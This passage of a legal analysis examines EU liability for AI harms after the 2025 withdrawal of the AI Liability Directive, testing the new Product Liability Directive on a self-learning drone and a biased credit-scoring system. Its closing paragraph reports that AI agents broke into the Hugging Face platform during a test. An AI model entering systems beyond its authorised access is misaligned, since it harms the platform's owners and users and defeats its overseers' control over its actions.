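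The Commission also excluded cases in which an AI system only gives information or advice and a person then decides what to do. If a nurse gave a patient the wrong dose because of a chatbot's answer, the patient could not use the directive's presumptions, whichever category the model belonged to.

In July 2024 the Commission's services circulated an updated text, the *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to take account of the final AI Act. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

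### Citations of the chapter

Neither of Floridi's later papers cites the chapter he wrote with Durante. The omission is more surprising in the 2023 paper, which he wrote with the yearbook's two editors only a year after the chapter came out. Ziosi and colleagues cite Hacker's critique in five footnotes. They were examining how one proposal dealt with evidence, so they had less need of a work on the foundations of liability. Leaving the chapter out suggests that it had not become a starting point even for Floridi's collaborators, though it does not mean that he had changed his mind.

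Others paid the chapter little attention too. Altmetric's page for *A Legal Principles-Based Framework for AI Liability Regulation*, as stored in September 2024, showed five citations in the research database Dimensions, five readers on the reference manager Mendeley and one mention on X. The chapter was then less than two years old. Its paywall may have limited its readership, whereas Hacker's critique circulated as a free working paper and both of Floridi's later papers are free to read.

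## What EU law provides after the 2025 withdrawal, tested on two injuries

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). The Commission attributed the decision to having foreseen no agreement on the text, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). It promised to consider a revised proposal or a different approach, but has not yet proposed a replacement.

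### Arguments over the withdrawal

Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the files marked for withdrawal were stuck and unlikely to progress that year, Lexis+ reported, but Parliament had resumed work on this one. According to Parliament's history of the proposal, its legal affairs committee planned to vote in January 2026, and Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, wanted to continue. Parliament was divided, however, and in May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

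The announcement also came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Both sides argued for uniform law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, the member steering the proposal through Parliament, replied that withdrawing it would leave "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*. Voss's argument is stronger, because the 27 systems exist with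 or without the directive, and the directive would at least have given them common rules of evidence.

In his July 2025 study for the legal affairs committee, Bertolini rejected both positions. He expected withdrawal to bring more national laws and more litigation, but thought adopting the directive unchanged would be worse, because courts would have kept using familiar national rules and the EU would have found it harder to pass something better later. He preferred a version with its own fault-based rule for high-risk systems to either option, but his first choice was strict liability for those systems, ideally in a regulation.

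Under his preferred scheme, the victim would claim from a single operator, the party that controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator could recover money from other companies in the supply chain and cover the rest through insurance and prices. The victim would not need disclosure or presumptions, because she would not have to prove fault or identify which company caused the error.

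The scheme needs a rule for choosing one operator before the accident, such as the expert group's test of who has more control. Bertolini takes his definition of an operator from the 2020 draft regulation, which recognised two kinds. He also suggests using the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer, but those are two parties as well.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission's other 2022 proposal became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It keeps the basic structure of the 1985 directive, so a victim must still prove a defect but not fault. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for it.

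A product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can no longer defend itself by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates.

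The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Once a victim has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, this directive leaves requests for evidence before a lawsuit to national law.

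A court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. It presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. In complex cases, if the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. She can establish that difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

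Victims can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the destruction of data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for work. Only natural persons can claim. National law may not cap the compensation, and the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

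Bertolini considers these changes procedural. Victims brought few cases under the 1985 directive and won fewer, and liability under the new one still depends on whether a product was unsafe. The new directive also keeps the development risk defence, although Member States may exclude it in some circumstances. He may be too pessimistic about the procedural changes, since he partly blames the old directive's failure on the burden of proof, which the new presumptions lighten. How much the presumptions help will depend on when judges consider proof "excessively" difficult.

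The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs those placed on the market before that date, so courts will apply both for years. Read literally, neither covers a product placed on the market on 9 December itself, though the new directive's preamble suggests that the new one does.

Member States have until the same day to transpose the directive into national law. By summer 2026 Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with Member State transposition*. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That makes at least four of the 27. Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reported.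 The delay matters because a victim generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. An Austrian court would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows.

### A drone that has changed through learning

Suppose a shop in a country that has transposed the directive buys a new delivery drone in 2027. The manufacturer keeps sending updates, and the drone learns from its own flights. Over several months, it learns to save battery by flying lower on approach. It then hits a passer-by, whose injuries cost her €3 million. The shop had monitored the drone and installed every update, and the manufacturer had tested it as carefully as its competitors test theirs.

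| Law | Whom she can sue | What she must prove | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft regulation, drone listed as high-risk | The shop | The drone's operation caused her injury | €2 million, the ceiling |
| 2020 draft regulation, drone not listed | The shop | The same; the court presumes fault | Nothing, if the shop proves its diligence |
| AI Liability Directive as proposed | The shop or the manufacturer | Fault, and that the drone's output injured her | Nothing, because neither was at fault |
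| New Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Defect, damage and causal link, with the help of presumptions | €3 million, if the drone was defective |
| National fault-based law | The shop or the manufacturer | Fault, damage and causal link | Nothing, because neither was at fault |

(Alongside the 2020 draft, she could have brought a separate claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 directive.)

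Her claim under the new directive depends on whether the drone counts as "defective". She could argue that a delivery drone that flies into someone on an ordinary evening has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer might reply that even a good drone occasionally hits someone who steps into its path. She could then ask for the flight records and, if they are too complex for her to prove the defect, argue that a defect is at least likely. If the records showed the drone flying lower on each approach, that would be strong evidence.

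The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the product learned the behaviour, because it could still send updates. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer could still raise the development risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Article 11 refers both to knowledge at the time of sale and to knowledge during the period of control, and leaves open which counts. The low approaches did not exist on the day of sale, but anyone with the flight records could have found them by the evening of the accident. The later date fits better with the rest of the directive, which ties liability to continuing control.

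She may not need the new directive, because some countries already have strict liability for aircraft. In Germany the keeper of a drone is liable without fault, up to a legal limit. She could claim up to that limit from the shop and the rest from the manufacturer, since the directive leaves other national grounds of liability intact.

Floridi's theory of faultless responsibility holds every causally relevant agent responsible for the whole harm by default. The new directive comes fairly close to this on the manufacturing side. If a separate company had written faulty navigation software, or supplied faulty traffic data as part of the product, the passer-by could claim the whole sum from that company or from the drone's manufacturer. But the directive does not cover the shop, which chose the route and the hour. The 2020 draft would have made the shop strictly liable, though the draft's cap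 would have left €1 million unpaid. The proposed AI Liability Directive fits the theory worst, because careful companies would have owed nothing.

Bertolini's proposal to hold a single operator liable fits only indirectly, because one company would pay the passer-by and the others would be held responsible only when that company sought its money back from them. The victim loses nothing if the operator is insured. But the other companies have less reason to be careful if the operator cannot prove how each of them contributed to the injury.

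### A biased credit-scoring system

A bank uses a credit-scoring system that a software firm trained on old lending decisions. The system gives low scores to people from districts where many residents belong to an ethnic minority, and the bank automatically refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. She borrows elsewhere and pays €3,000 more in interest.

She can recover nothing from the bank or the software firm under the new Product Liability Directive, because her loss is purely financial and discrimination does not trigger liability by itself. If the refusal had caused medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that kind of damage, but she would still have to persuade a court that a biased score makes software *unsafe*.

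The 2020 draft regulation would have given her a claim against the bank, and against the software firm if it still provided data and support. Credit scoring was not on the committee's list of high-risk systems, so the court would have presumed fault. She would have had to prove that the system caused her significant immaterial harm leading to a verifiable economic loss. The €3,000 loss is easy to verify, but a court might not have considered the harm from one refusal significant. To rebut the presumption of fault, the bank would have had to prove that it chose and monitored the system diligently, which would have been difficult if it had never compared refusals across districts. National law would have determined the amount of compensation.

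The AI Liability Directive could have made a real difference in this case too. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so she could have asked a court to order the bank or the firm to disclose its records. If these showed that the firm had never examined its training data for bias, she could have used them to prove a breach of the AI Act. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that the score led to the refusal, and national law would have decided whether the €3,000 was recoverable. The presumption would not have applied if a bank employee had made the final decision, using the score as advice.

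Without that directive, she must prove under ordinary fault-based law that the bank or the firm was careless, usually without seeing the records. Even if she proves it, compensation depends on the country. French law can compensate a purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law generally does not.

Her best claim is under discrimination law. An EU directive of 2000 prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to services, including loans. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none, and she does not have to show that it was careless. EU data protection law also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The withdrawal therefore hurts her less than a comparison of AI liability laws suggests. An applicant refused because of her religion or age is worse off. The EU's rules against discrimination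 on those grounds cover employment but not loans, so she must rely on her own country's law.

On Floridi's account, the bank and the software firm would each be fully responsible for the loan refusal, even if neither intended it. His theory applies to any morally bad outcome, whereas the new Product Liability Directive covers only certain kinds of loss. The loan applicant's loss is not one of them, so the rules that treat software as a product and ease the burden of proof don't help the applicant.

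### Calls for a new law

In October 2026 members of Parliament argued over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen had also described the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act is no substitute for liability rules, because it lets regulators fine a company without giving an injured person a right to compensation.

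The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Her comparison is a good argument for the new Product Liability Directive, which already treats the two alike, but a weaker one for another law, because product liability does not make a charger's manufacturer pay for purely financial loss either.

She has a stronger case when she asks for rules that cover testing and development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under the new directive even if the agents had been a finished product on sale in Europe.
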